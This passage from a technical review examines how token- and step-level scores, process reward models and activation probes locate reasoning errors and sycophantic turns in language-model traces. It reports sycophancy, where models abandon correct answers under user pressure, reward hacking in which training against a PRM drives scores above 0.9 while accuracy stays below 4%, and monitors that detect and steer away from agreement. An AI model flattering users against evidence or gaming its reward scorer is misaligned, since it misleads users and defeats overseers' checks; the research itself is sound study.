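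This holds only when the effect is spread over the tokens, as He and Li acknowledge. In step S3 of the ticket trace, a single number could account for the whole fall of 0.30, and 82 rollouts would then be enough to detect it. The pivotal tokens in the Phi-4 work are also single tokens with large effects. The statistical case for using steps is therefore strongest when failures are gradual, as in the traces that drifted towards a hinted answer.

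Small effects are also hard to measure for whole steps. He and Li evaluated 30,000 steps by a small Qwen3 model with 128 rollouts per state, 11.5 million continuations in all. In successful traces, 32.6% of the steps lowered the estimated chance of success, and in failed traces, 30.2% raised it. The average change was only +0.032 in successful traces and −0.021 in failed ones, while the standard error of a single estimate can be as large as 0.06. Many of the individual signs must therefore be wrong, although the averages are precise.

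Their other objection is that token scores depend on how the software divides text into tokens. A long word may be one token or several, and "but" can be a different token when it is capitalized or preceded by a space. Dividing the text differently changes the token scores but not their sum over the step, which depends only on the success probability at the step's start and end.

Steps have a similar weakness, since someone has to decide where they begin and end. If S2 and S3 of the ticket trace count as one step, success falls by 0.77 in that step. If they count as two, the falls are 0.47 and 0.30, and the larger one is not at the false statement. He and Li asked their models to number the steps. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 99.6% of its traces and a small Gemma model in 75.4%. For the rest, He and Li relied on other headings, and they treated a response without clear divisions as one step. A longer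 step is more likely to contain both the decision that led to failure and the mistake. When it does, the fall in success points to the right passage, but a reader still has to find the mistake within it.

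## Do the scores reflect what each token contributed?

Counting S2 and S3 of the ticket trace as one step moves the largest fall without changing the total. The blame can also move when the steps stay as they are. Suppose four steps have rewards of 0.1, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.1, so that step 3 looks like the mistake. Now assign an arbitrary number Φ to each point in the text, and add to every step's reward the change in Φ over that step. If Φ is −0.7 after step 2 and 0 everywhere else, the rewards become:

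| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Change in Φ | 0 | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| New reward | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The total is still −0.3, but the scores now place the error at step 2. This operation, called reward shaping, limits what anyone can learn about single tokens from scores for whole answers.

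### What the total leaves open

For a written trace, shaping can produce any division of the credit that has the same total. Let $r_1,\dots,r_T$ be one set of rewards and $r'_1,\dots,r'_T$ any other set with the same sum. The choice

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{i\le t}(r'_i-r_i)$$

turns the first set into the second, and it is 0 at the start and at the end. The same recipe works for all traces at once, because a given stretch of text has only one beginning and so never needs two values of Φ. Labels for right and wrong answers therefore can't single out one division any more than preferences can. As Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, point out, a model can learn to divide the credit only by adding structure from data or prior knowledge. Nikulkov's outcome-trained scorer, for example, finds errors because its training also requires the score at every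 point to forecast the final one.

A reward can penalize the wrong step and still be a sound training target. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policy, a result that Rafailov and colleagues build on. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a reward is assigned to the right steps.

Each scoring method chooses Φ by its own convention. Rollout advantages start from an outcome reward at the last token and use the success probability as Φ. This is the only choice that makes the rewards average zero over the model's possible next tokens at every point. The implicit reward uses $W$, the highest obtainable total of reward minus penalty, so it depends on a reference model and a value of β. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the implicit reward is not unique under shaping, and they adopt the log-ratio partly because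 anyone with the same two models will compute the same numbers. A gradient-based split depends on which token serves as the blank. PRM scores don't have to add up to any particular total, and the step labels determine which steps get the blame.

Rollouts avoid this ambiguity because they fix which model continues the trace and what it would have written instead. The total doesn't determine either choice, so a score computed without rollouts needs separate evidence that it tracks a token's effect.

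### When a log-ratio ranks tokens correctly

Scores that compare two likelihoods are much cheaper than rollouts, and in one ideal case they do rank tokens by their effect. Take all the ways in which a trace might continue from state $s$, and sort them into those that succeed and those that fail. Let $q_1(v\mid s)$ be the probability that the next token is $v$ among the successes, and $q_0(v\mid s)$ the same probability among the failures. Write $p$ for the chance of success before the token and $p_v$ for the chance once the model has written $v$. It follows from Bayes' rule that

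$$\log q_1(v\mid s)-\log q_0(v\mid s)=\log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the ticket trace, the wrong 30 lowers the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.15, while the correct 36 raises it from 0.45 to 0.95. The log-ratio on the left is about −1.5 for 30 and +3.1 for 36. Any token that makes success more likely gets a positive score, and the token that raises the chance of success the most gets the highest score.

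The sizes of the scores are less reliable than their ranking. A token that raises the chance of success from 0.98 to 0.999 scores +3.0, almost as much as the 36, although it barely changes the chance of success. The largest fall in this score can therefore occur at a different token from the largest fall in the chance of success.

Getting $q_1$ and $q_0$ for a real trace requires running many continuations. Some training methods instead use the model's predictions after it has read a helpful text and after it has read a misleading one. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the guarantee may then fail, because it requires the two sets of predictions to describe the successes and failures of the same process. The two texts may differ in length, format or the numbers they reveal, and each difference can change a token's likelihood for reasons unrelated to success.

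### A test on competition problems

Nguyen and colleagues tested the replacement with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on AIME 2025. For each attempt, a judge model read the problem, the attempt, the reference solution and the verdict, then wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but wrong one. A token's score was its log-probability after the helpful explanation minus its log-probability after the wrong one. They subtracted from this the average score of the tokens the model might have written at that position, and limited extreme values. They then averaged the results over each attempt.

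The measure is the AUC, the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random incorrect one. True advantages would have an AUC of 1, because they add up to $R-V_0$, which is positive for a success and negative for a failure. The score's AUC was 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.483 to 0.524), where chance is 0.5. After a correction for length, it fell to 0.474, which means incorrect attempts scored higher slightly more often than correct ones.

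Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the score must also fail at the level of tokens. This goes slightly too far, because a score could rank the candidate tokens correctly at every position but use a larger scale at some positions than at others, which could make the average over the trace misleading. But the result is still hard to reconcile with treating the scores as amounts of credit, as a search for the largest drop in score must do.

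The hints contained useful information. When another judge model received the same inputs, it picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time. The solver's token likelihoods didn't reflect that information.

A second concern is that feedback written about an attempt may simply match that attempt. If a model writes 0 or 1 and a judge's feedback repeats whatever the model wrote, both answers agree perfectly with their feedback, so the agreement gives no reason to prefer either. To remove this effect, Nguyen and colleagues also scored attempts with feedback on a different attempt at the same problem. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on biology questions with a simpler hint that states the correct answer.

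| Test | Hint | AUC, all attempts | AUC, attempts at the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Feedback on the same attempt | 0.588 | 0.609 |
| AIME 2025 | Feedback on another attempt, some values masked | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| AIME 2025 | Feedback on another attempt, with correct facts | 0.416 | 0.587 |
| Biology, thinking mode off | The correct answer | 0.924 | 0.833 |
| Biology, thinking mode on | The correct answer | 0.813 | 0.709 |

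The biology scores separate right from wrong attempts well, but this isn't evidence that they locate mistakes. A hint that states the answer should make that answer more likely and any other less likely, so the final few tokens could produce much of the separation. Han and colleagues' critic likewise predicted the outcome almost perfectly on number puzzles but did not distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. The model, the subject and the hint all differ between the two tests, so it is unclear which explains the contrast.

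Nguyen and colleagues also scored each token by the plain log-ratio between the model with the helpful text and the model without it. The average score was −0.033 per token in correct attempts and −0.050 in incorrect ones. Like the implicit reward, this log-ratio can't be positive on average for tokens that the model samples itself, however good the hint is. The negative average for correct attempts therefore doesn't show that the signal points in the wrong direction, which is how they interpreted it. Only the small difference of 0.017 between correct and incorrect attempts carries information about the outcome. Subtracting the average at each position removes the negative bias but can also turn a token's score from negative to positive, so readers need to know whether this correction was made before they can interpret the sign.

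### Where the weight falls, and what training does with it

In a separate analysis of the AIME scores, 57–71% of the total weight fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one token is almost certain.

Noise probably explains most of this concentration, since the AIME scores didn't separate right from wrong attempts at all. At an uncertain position, a likelihood can change easily for trivial reasons, such as a preference between two equivalent words. Zhao and colleagues found that implicit rewards were noisier at such positions, though the relationship weakened for tokens with large rewards. Some of the concentration may still be correct, because rollouts also find many of the real drops at tokens that were not the model's first choice, which occur only where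 the model has some doubt.

On AIME, gpt-oss-20b reached 64.2% when trained with outcome rewards alone. Nguyen and colleagues tried five ways of adding the token scores, and accuracy reached only 24.2–33.9%. On 50 held-out biology questions, training with the scores raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3% with thinking mode off and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it on. These gains are relative to the model before training, so they don't show whether the token scores were better than outcome rewards.

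A real training gain can have little to do with crediting the right tokens. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues in which the hint was a worked solution to a different problem. Much of the gain remained, even when that solution was deliberately corrupted. Such a hint can't show which tokens helped with the problem being solved, so the remaining gain must have come from something else, perhaps a general change in how the model writes.

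### Opposite verdicts, similar scores

Under Bayes' rule, the wrong 30 in the ticket trace gets a negative score with a hint that the attempt is right and a positive score with a hint that it is wrong. The score of every token that matters should change sign in this way, so a simple check is to switch the hint and see whether it does.

He, Wu and Wang (2026) ran this check in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* on 400 traces, four for each of 100 mathematics problems. They kept each trace fixed and computed the probability of every token three times: without a hint, after a text that lavishly praised the solution as correct, and after a text that just as strongly condemned it as wrong.

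Depending on model size, 82–85% of the tokens hardly changed under either verdict, which is reasonable because most tokens don't affect the outcome. Another 8–10% changed noticeably under both verdicts, and 91.4–95.8% of those moved in the same direction both times. If the scores measured credit, these tokens should usually have moved in opposite directions. Most of the change evidently came from having an evaluation in the prompt, whatever its verdict.

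The exaggerated language probably wasn't responsible, because He and colleagues came to the same conclusion with three plainer pairs of hints. One pair only stated the outcome, another affirmed or denied the correct answer, and the third gave a correct or an incorrect reference solution.

Across the whole vocabulary, including words the model didn't write, an average of 58% of the combined change fell on the same words in the same direction under both verdicts. Subtracting one set of changes from the other would remove this common part. The two-sided score makes that kind of subtraction, and on AIME it was still no better than chance, though that test used a different model and different texts. The remainder may depend more on wording than on the verdict.

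The largest changes in score were often at words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while scores for digits and operators mostly changed little. Under the favourable verdict, the score for the digit 1 barely changed in about 152,000 cases and showed a large increase in fewer than 1,600. Harne and colleagues found much of the signal on punctuation and other inconsequential tokens. This is a serious problem for finding miscalculations. The error in the ticket trace, for example, is a number, and a score that rarely changes at numbers would probably miss it.

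Words like "Wait" may still matter. He and colleagues call them substitutable, but likelihood changes alone can't show how much a word affects the outcome. Bogdan and colleagues measured the effects of whole sentences and found that plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations. A correction that begins with "Wait" may save the trace and so matter more than a restatement that begins with "So". The evidence that these scores have the wrong direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fall on the wrong tokens.

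He and colleagues then trained models by giving less credit to the tokens that the verdicts affected most. The outcome reward alone decided whether the credit was positive or negative. This worked better than uniform credit, whereas one would expect it to work worse if the most affected tokens were the decisive ones.

### Uncertainty can follow a mistake

If a score puts most of its weight on uncertain tokens, it matters whether uncertainty comes before or after a mistake. In *ACPO*, Xie, You and colleagues (2026) collected eight attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base at each of 60 AIME problems and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect attempts. Two language models proposed the location of the first error in each incorrect attempt, and a person checked it. Xie and colleagues then matched each error to the corresponding passage in a correct attempt at the same problem.

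Before the error, the model was about equally uncertain in the correct and incorrect attempts. Afterwards, its uncertainty rose in the incorrect attempts and stayed fairly steady in the correct ones. In one example, the incorrect solution introduced a variable without justification, and the model remained more uncertain for a long stretch afterwards.

A penalty that grows with uncertainty would therefore fall mostly on tokens after the error. This may help explain why the heavily weighted tokens on AIME were uninformative, although Nguyen and colleagues used a different model and didn't mark the errors. The evidence is also thin, since only eight problems had suitable attempts. These gave 64 traces, which the 91 pairs reuse several times. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty profiles don't locate errors by themselves. They use the finding only to justify a training rule that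 penalizes confident tokens more than uncertain ones in failed traces.

Another approach looks for tokens that are unusually improbable. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, were concerned with traces that reach the right answer despite local errors. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark such errors in successful traces by a small Qwen3 model, and found between 1,942 and 3,119 affected tokens at each stage of training that they checked. Marking errors throughout training would cost too much, so they use rarity as a substitute. If a token has probability $p_t$ and the model's entropy at that position is $H_t$, their risk score is

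$$\rho_t = -\log p_t - H_t + \log\alpha,$$

with a constant α between 0 and 1. The first term measures how surprising the token is, and the entropy is how surprising the model's own choices are on average. The score is positive only for tokens that are much rarer than usual for that position, and training then reduces their positive credit.

This might catch slips that come from random sampling, but it fails on the ticket trace. The model writes the wrong 30 with probability 0.625 and the correct 36 with probability 0.375, so the entropy is 0.66. The surprise is 0.47 for 30 and 0.98 for 36. The correct number gets the higher risk score because the model makes this mistake more often than not. No measure based only on the model's own probabilities can detect an error when the model gives it a higher probability than the correct answer.

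### Scores that do find decisive tokens

More encouraging evidence comes from Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their scores measure how much a token affects the probabilities that the model gives to different final answers. The direct version replaces the token with padding, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, and compares the answer probabilities before and after, $P$ and $P^{(t)}$:

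$$I_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P^{(t)}\big).$$

By a standard inequality, masking a token with score $I_t$ changes the probability of the correct answer by at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, so masking a token that scores 0.02 changes it by at most 0.1. A faster version adds a little random noise to the representations of all the tokens and uses the gradient to estimate how much each one contributes to the change in the answer. Compared with uniform credit, training took 4.2 times as long per token with masking and 1.4 times as long with the gradient.

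To check the scores, Li and colleagues took 500 traces by Qwen2.5-7B. In the correct traces, they replaced each token in turn with the model's second choice and let the model finish by always writing its most probable token. They counted the original token as decisive if the answer became wrong. They then ranked the tokens by score and counted the decisive tokens near the top. Both scores placed substantially more decisive tokens there than entropy did, at every cutoff they considered, and masking did best.

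This is a better test than comparing training results because the model continues from the changed token, and we use its answer to judge the token's effect. Masking did surprisingly well, given that it ignores much of what a token does. Masking the 30 in S3 of the ticket trace leaves "180 − 30 = 150" in S4, so the answer would probably stay the same. Masking can therefore make an early mistake look harmless once later steps have copied it.

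But entropy was a fairly weak baseline for this test. When the model is very uncertain, its second choice is often about as good as its first, so replacing the token seldom breaks the solution. The second choice is more likely to be an error when the model is confident, so the test tends to count confident tokens as decisive, and a ranking by entropy puts those last. The test also used only one continuation per replacement, which may not be typical.

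The main limitation for finding errors is that the test uses correct traces. It identifies tokens whose replacement would ruin a good solution, which may be a different task from finding the token that ruined a bad one. The scores are also never negative, so they don't distinguish a token that led to the right answer from one that led away from it. Li and colleagues add that padding is unlike any edit in normal text, and that the model's answer probabilities are only a substitute for checking the answer.

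In their training results, averaged over several mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.3 with uniform credit, 51.1 with random token weights as a control, 52.5 with weights from entropy, 53.2 with the gradient score and 53.7 with masking. Random weights barely lowered the score, which suggests that the fall of 30 to 40 points in the AIME experiment was not caused only by noise in the size of the credit. The comparison is limited, though, because random weights only scale a trace's credit up or down, while the AIME scores were added to it and could turn a small reward into a penalty.

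### What process reward models respond to

PRMs learn from step labels, so shaping is less of a problem for them. Their scores may still reflect how the reasoning looks rather than the reasoning itself. Researchers can test this by changing part of the input and scoring the trace again.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how scores from process and outcome reward models in two public families changed when they removed the question, swapped it with another, changed its numbers, or removed some of the solution's steps. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping it had a larger effect, and changing its numbers had the largest effect of these three, especially on GSM8K. They conclude that the scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem.

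They also had the scorers choose the best of several solutions after each change. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Scorer | Without a scorer | Full input | Question removed | Question swapped | Last half of steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork PRM 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
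| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork PRM 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RLHFlow PRM 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RLHFlow outcome model 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |

In the first two rows, even the full input adds only two or three points, so changing it can make little difference. With the weaker Llama model, removing the question reduces the benefit by about a quarter, and swapping it eliminates the benefit. So the scorers do use the question when they have it. They may often work without it because a solution tends to repeat the numbers and conditions it needs.

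The large change in scores when the question's numbers change is also desirable, because correctness depends largely on consistency with the question. If the tickets cost 13 instead of 12, a solution that begins with 12 × 15 is wrong, and a good scorer should give it a lower score.

Still, the results of Xu and colleagues suggest which errors such scorers could miss. A scorer can reject "a fifth of 180 is 30" without the question, because the arithmetic is wrong. But if the model had misread the discount and written "a sixth of 180 is 30", every line would be true and follow from the one before, and only a comparison with the question would reveal the mistake. A scorer that gives the question little weight could accept the entire trace.

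Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied eight kinds of change to ProcessBench solutions. Four kept the meaning and four did not. They scored each solution before and after with two PRMs whose scores run from 0 to 1, and their summary gives these average changes:

| Change to the input | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
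| Steps made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Steps made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Changes of wording had almost no effect on either PRM's scores. Changes of meaning had uneven effects. A false assumption reduced the Qwen PRM's score to almost nothing for some solutions but hardly changed it for others. The results for swapped questions are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its discussion describes strong penalties from the Skywork PRM and almost none from the Qwen PRM, but the averages show a larger fall for Qwen.

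The two PRMs also estimate different things, which may explain part of the gap for false assumptions. The Qwen PRM scores each step for correctness, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, and they used its score for the last step. In their example of a false assumption, the solution includes an unsupported claim that two numbers are greater than 20. If the later steps never use that claim, the answer doesn't change, so an estimate of success should not fall sharply even though a correctness score should. Skywork's small fall may therefore be partly right for what it estimates.

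The Qwen PRM's average scores don't support Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. A false assumption leaves the text fluent, yet it lowered this PRM's score by 0.78 on average, so more than half of the altered solutions must have lost over half a point. A fluency detector should also respond to changes of style, and neither PRM did so appreciably. The same Qwen model had an F1 of 73.5 on the original ProcessBench solutions, which were all written by language models and presumably read smoothly, so fluency alone could hardly show which step contains the first error. The conclusion fits weaker PRMs better, such as those that accepted almost every step in PRMBench, sound or faulty.

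Their stronger evidence is that when they trained a model to maximise a PRM's score, rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The PRM could still be good at finding ordinary errors, because it learned from solutions that models wrote in order to solve problems. Optimisation instead favours whatever text the PRM overrates, including text unlike anything in its training data. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning if the model that wrote the trace was trained against the same PRM.

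## Can they find where a model gives in to the user?

A PRM that checks whether each line is true and follows from the one before can miss that the model misread the question, and it may miss sycophancy for a similar reason. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user against the evidence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) uses the term for cases where a model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly on its own.

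Suppose the buyer in the ticket trace had added, "I think the change should be 50." A sycophantic model might assume that the shop rounds discounts down to the nearest ten, take 30 off the price and arrive at 50. The arithmetic is correct, and the assumption isn't plainly false. The fault is that the model would not have made it without the user's remark.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ the evidence in the prompt and $P$ a form of social pressure, such as a claim to expertise. A model is independent of pressure if

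$$\pi(y\mid P,C,Q)=\pi(y\mid C,Q)$$

for every response $y$. An argument from the user counts as evidence, while "As a doctor, you should agree with me" counts as pressure. Sycophancy is then a difference between two distributions of responses, which a single trace can't reveal. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, accept this consequence. To judge whether a response is sycophantic, their grader compares it with fresh responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion.

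### Sentences that turn the answer

Duszenko looked for the sentences at which models give in, using conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5. In these conversations, a user shares a worry or a personal story, then asks a multiple-choice science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko chose long conversations because a wrong suggestion in a single message often failed to sway the models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models also gave in more often after several rounds of pressure than after one.

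The study covered four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A question was eligible for a model if that model answered it correctly in more than half of ten trials without pressure. This is a lenient test, since a model that passes with six correct answers out of ten will make some of the same errors even without pressure.

Duszenko then sampled 20 rollouts from each sentence boundary. If $V_k$ is the success probability after sentence $k$, the importance of the sentence is

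$$\text{Imp}(s_k)=V_{k-1}-V_k,$$

which is the advantage with its sign reversed. A sycophantic anchor is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.50, and a correct reasoning anchor is one with an importance of −0.50 or less. The high threshold matters with so few rollouts. When success is near one half, a sentence with no effect passes it by chance about twice in a thousand. At a threshold of 0.1, which Duszenko also tried, such a sentence passes 64% of the time.

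The most detailed results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 101 sycophantic traces and 408 correct ones. A strong anchor appeared in 87% of the sycophantic traces and 13% of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the trace. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy depends on individual sentences, while support for correct reasoning is spread over many steps.

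Arithmetic may explain part of that contrast. The changes along a trace add up to the final outcome minus the starting value, so a trace that starts with a 0.8 chance of success must lose 0.8 in total if it fails but gains only 0.2 if it succeeds. A successful trace that starts there can contain a change of 0.50 only if its chance of success falls well below 0.8 along the way. Starting values near 0.8 are plausible because four fifths of the traces ended correctly.

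The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with the idea of commitment. Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but the percentages above imply that only about 140 traces contained an anchor of either kind, which works out to ten or more per trace. Each anchor cuts the chance of success by at least 0.50, so that chance must have recovered repeatedly between anchors. Either most of these sentences didn't commit the model to anything, or the count includes sentences that don't meet the definition.

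Claude Opus 4.5 sorted the anchors into six types. The most common were false rationalization (41%), deference to the user's answer (22%) and confused capitulation (18%). Some of the published examples are true statements, such as the remark, labelled "false rationalization", that bacteria live everywhere from the deep ocean to hot springs. Another anchor reads, "I want to keep the tone encouraging". A scorer that checks each sentence for truth should not reject either. The instructions given to Claude described every sentence as a sycophantic anchor and included no category for harmless ones, so the percentages don't measure how many anchors were recognisably faulty.

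### A running score for the answer

Duszenko also followed the model's answer through the trace without rollouts. At each sentence boundary, the method appends "the answer is" with each option in turn and measures how probable the model finds it. The running score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}.$$

In the main example, a user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village in Japan, then asks which geological events are most common along tectonic plate boundaries and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. The last column converts the score into the probability that the model would pick the correct answer if it had to choose between that and the user's suggestion.

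| Sentence, in summary | Change | Score afterwards | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Hurricanes and tornadoes have more to do with weather | +1.9 | +4.5 | 99% |
| 4. Sedimentation happens in many environments | +0.9 | +5.4 | 99.5% |
| 5. A tsunami destroyed the user's village, so tidal waves and sedimentation seem likely | −7.8 | −2.4 | 8% |
| 6. Earthquakes and volcanoes are related, but the question is about what is most common | +2.4 | 0.0 | 50% |
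| 7. Undersea earthquakes can trigger tsunamis | −0.6 | −0.6 | 35% |

This is the closest existing evidence that a per-step score can show where a model gives in. The curve behaves much like a success probability and falls most at the sentence where the user's story replaces the geology. Computing the score also takes far less compute than rollouts. Duszenko describes the model as already committed after sentence 5, although sentence 6 brings the two answers back to even.

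However, the score measures what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning immediately, and Bogdan and colleagues found that such a measure can rank sentences differently from rollouts. Sentence 5 names an answer, so the model's immediate answer was bound to change there. Like other log-ratios, the score can also fall a long way while the probability hardly changes.

The score also requires both the correct answer and the user's suggestion. A monitor given only the suggestion could watch for a rise in the suggestion's probability, but that probability would also rise when the model reasons its way to a correct suggestion. A learned reward would have to tell these cases apart by itself. The tsunami curve therefore shows that the turn can be sharp enough to find, but not that a reward model would find it.

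### Signs of agreement in activations and text

Duszenko trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the anchors. For comparison, a text classifier used only word frequencies. The accuracies in the table give equal weight to both classes, so chance is 50%.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor? | Sycophantic anchor or neutral sentence? | Probe, threshold 0.2 | Text only, threshold 0.2 |
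|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 77.5% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 72.3% |

The headline range of 74–85% comes from the first column, where rollouts have already found the anchors and the probe only has to tell the two kinds apart. The range is 73–78% for finding an anchor among neutral sentences, which is closer to locating where the model gives in. If one sentence in five is an anchor and the probe is equally accurate on both classes, fewer than half of the sentences it flags will be anchors.

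The text classifier did as well as the probe for one model and clearly better for Falcon. This is mildly encouraging for reward models, which also use only the text. The word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, but searching for that word alone did little better than chance.

Duszenko also argues that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning, because probes were 55–68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73–78% at the anchor. This fits the Llama model, where accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy was already 68% at the end of the prompt and rose only to 77%, so most of the detectable signal came from the prompt.

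*MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar probes to monitor a model as it generates text. Every few sentences, the monitor averages the activations over the most recent tokens and computes a "sycophantic drift score" between 0 and 1. When the score is high, the system adjusts the activations to push the model away from agreeing with the user. It scores short windows because a few sycophantic sentences were hard to detect in the average over a long trace.

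The probes were trained on passages that GPT-4o picked out because they looked sycophantic, from traces that ended in the user's answer. The score therefore reflects the language of agreement, not whether a passage changed the outcome. The intervention had mixed results. On AIME problems where the user suggested a wrong answer, the adjusted models were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a majority vote over five attempts. But they also gave the user's wrong answer more often (13.7% compared with 4.6%), so some of the gain in accuracy must have come from something other than resistance to the user.

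### When the turn is not in the trace

If a model gives in to the user outside its written reasoning, no score for that reasoning can locate where it happens. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested this possibility with models that reason about images. They took cases in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried, and replaced the reasoning it wrote under pressure with its own correct reasoning from a run without pressure. They left the user's message in place and had the model produce only the answer.

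On MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures, 79.2% of the answers became correct. On PathVQA, where the models answered yes-or-no questions about pathology images, only 31.4% did. In most of the PathVQA cases, then, the model sided with the user even after sound reasoning, so a search for a faulty step would have found nothing. The MathVision result is harder to interpret because the restored reasoning may often have stated the answer, so that the model only had to copy it.

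Islam and colleagues also had three language models judge where the sycophancy began in each sycophantic trace: in its reading of the image, its derivation, an expression of doubt, its deference to the user or its final answer. The judges agreed less about this than about whether a trace was sycophantic. Anyone who tests a score against human or model labels of where sycophancy begins faces the same difficulty.

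### Reward models that side with the user

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that the reward often rises when a model gives in to the user, whereas using a reward to find sycophancy assumes that it falls. They tested five reward models that score whole responses, on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They kept only the questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user and scored the answers again.

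| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Every reward model preferred the correct answer on all of these questions when the user made no suggestion. The AllenAI model shows the clearest bias towards the user, since it prefers the user's answer for almost every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. DeBERTa, an older model, is harder to interpret. When the user suggested the correct answer, it switched to the wrong one 40% of the time, so its preferences may simply be unstable when the prompt changes.

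If a reward model like these scored a sycophantic trace sentence by sentence, the score could rise where the language model gives in to the user and fall most where it resists. Expressions of doubt could also be mistaken for errors, because Fein and colleagues found that the reward models chose correct answers less often when those answers included a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

The implicit reward may have the same bias, because DPO can itself train a model to agree with users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 agreed with users after each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled during DPO and then stayed about the same during reinforcement learning. If DPO raises the probability of a word that accepts the user's claim from 0.2 to 0.4, that word's implicit reward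 is $\beta\log(0.4/0.2)$, or about $+0.69\beta$. The alternatives together get $\beta\log(0.6/0.8)$, or about $-0.29\beta$, so the score would favor giving in to the user over resisting.

PRMs are trained on labels of correctness, so they are less likely to reward a step just for agreeing with the user. However, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to steps that sound right but are wrong. It traces this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, even in failed solutions. PRMs may therefore miss false rationalization, the most common type of sycophantic anchor, because it also sounds right but is wrong.

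### Taking agreement out of the reward

To stop a reward model from responding to agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues identified a direction in its activations that corresponds to agreement and deleted it. The same technique reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. It failed for agreement because reducing support for users' wrong suggestions also reduced support for correct ones or had other drawbacks. This is understandable, since a user's opinion is often useful evidence.

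*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds "Yes, you are right." to the start of some responses in the training data, then tests whether a reward model prefers flattering wrong answers. This design is useful for locating sycophancy because the position of the agreement is known, as with a planted error. But a fixed phrase at the start of a response is much easier to find than an argument that gradually shifts towards the user's view.

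Mohsin and colleagues instead give agreement its own term in the reward. Their total for a response is

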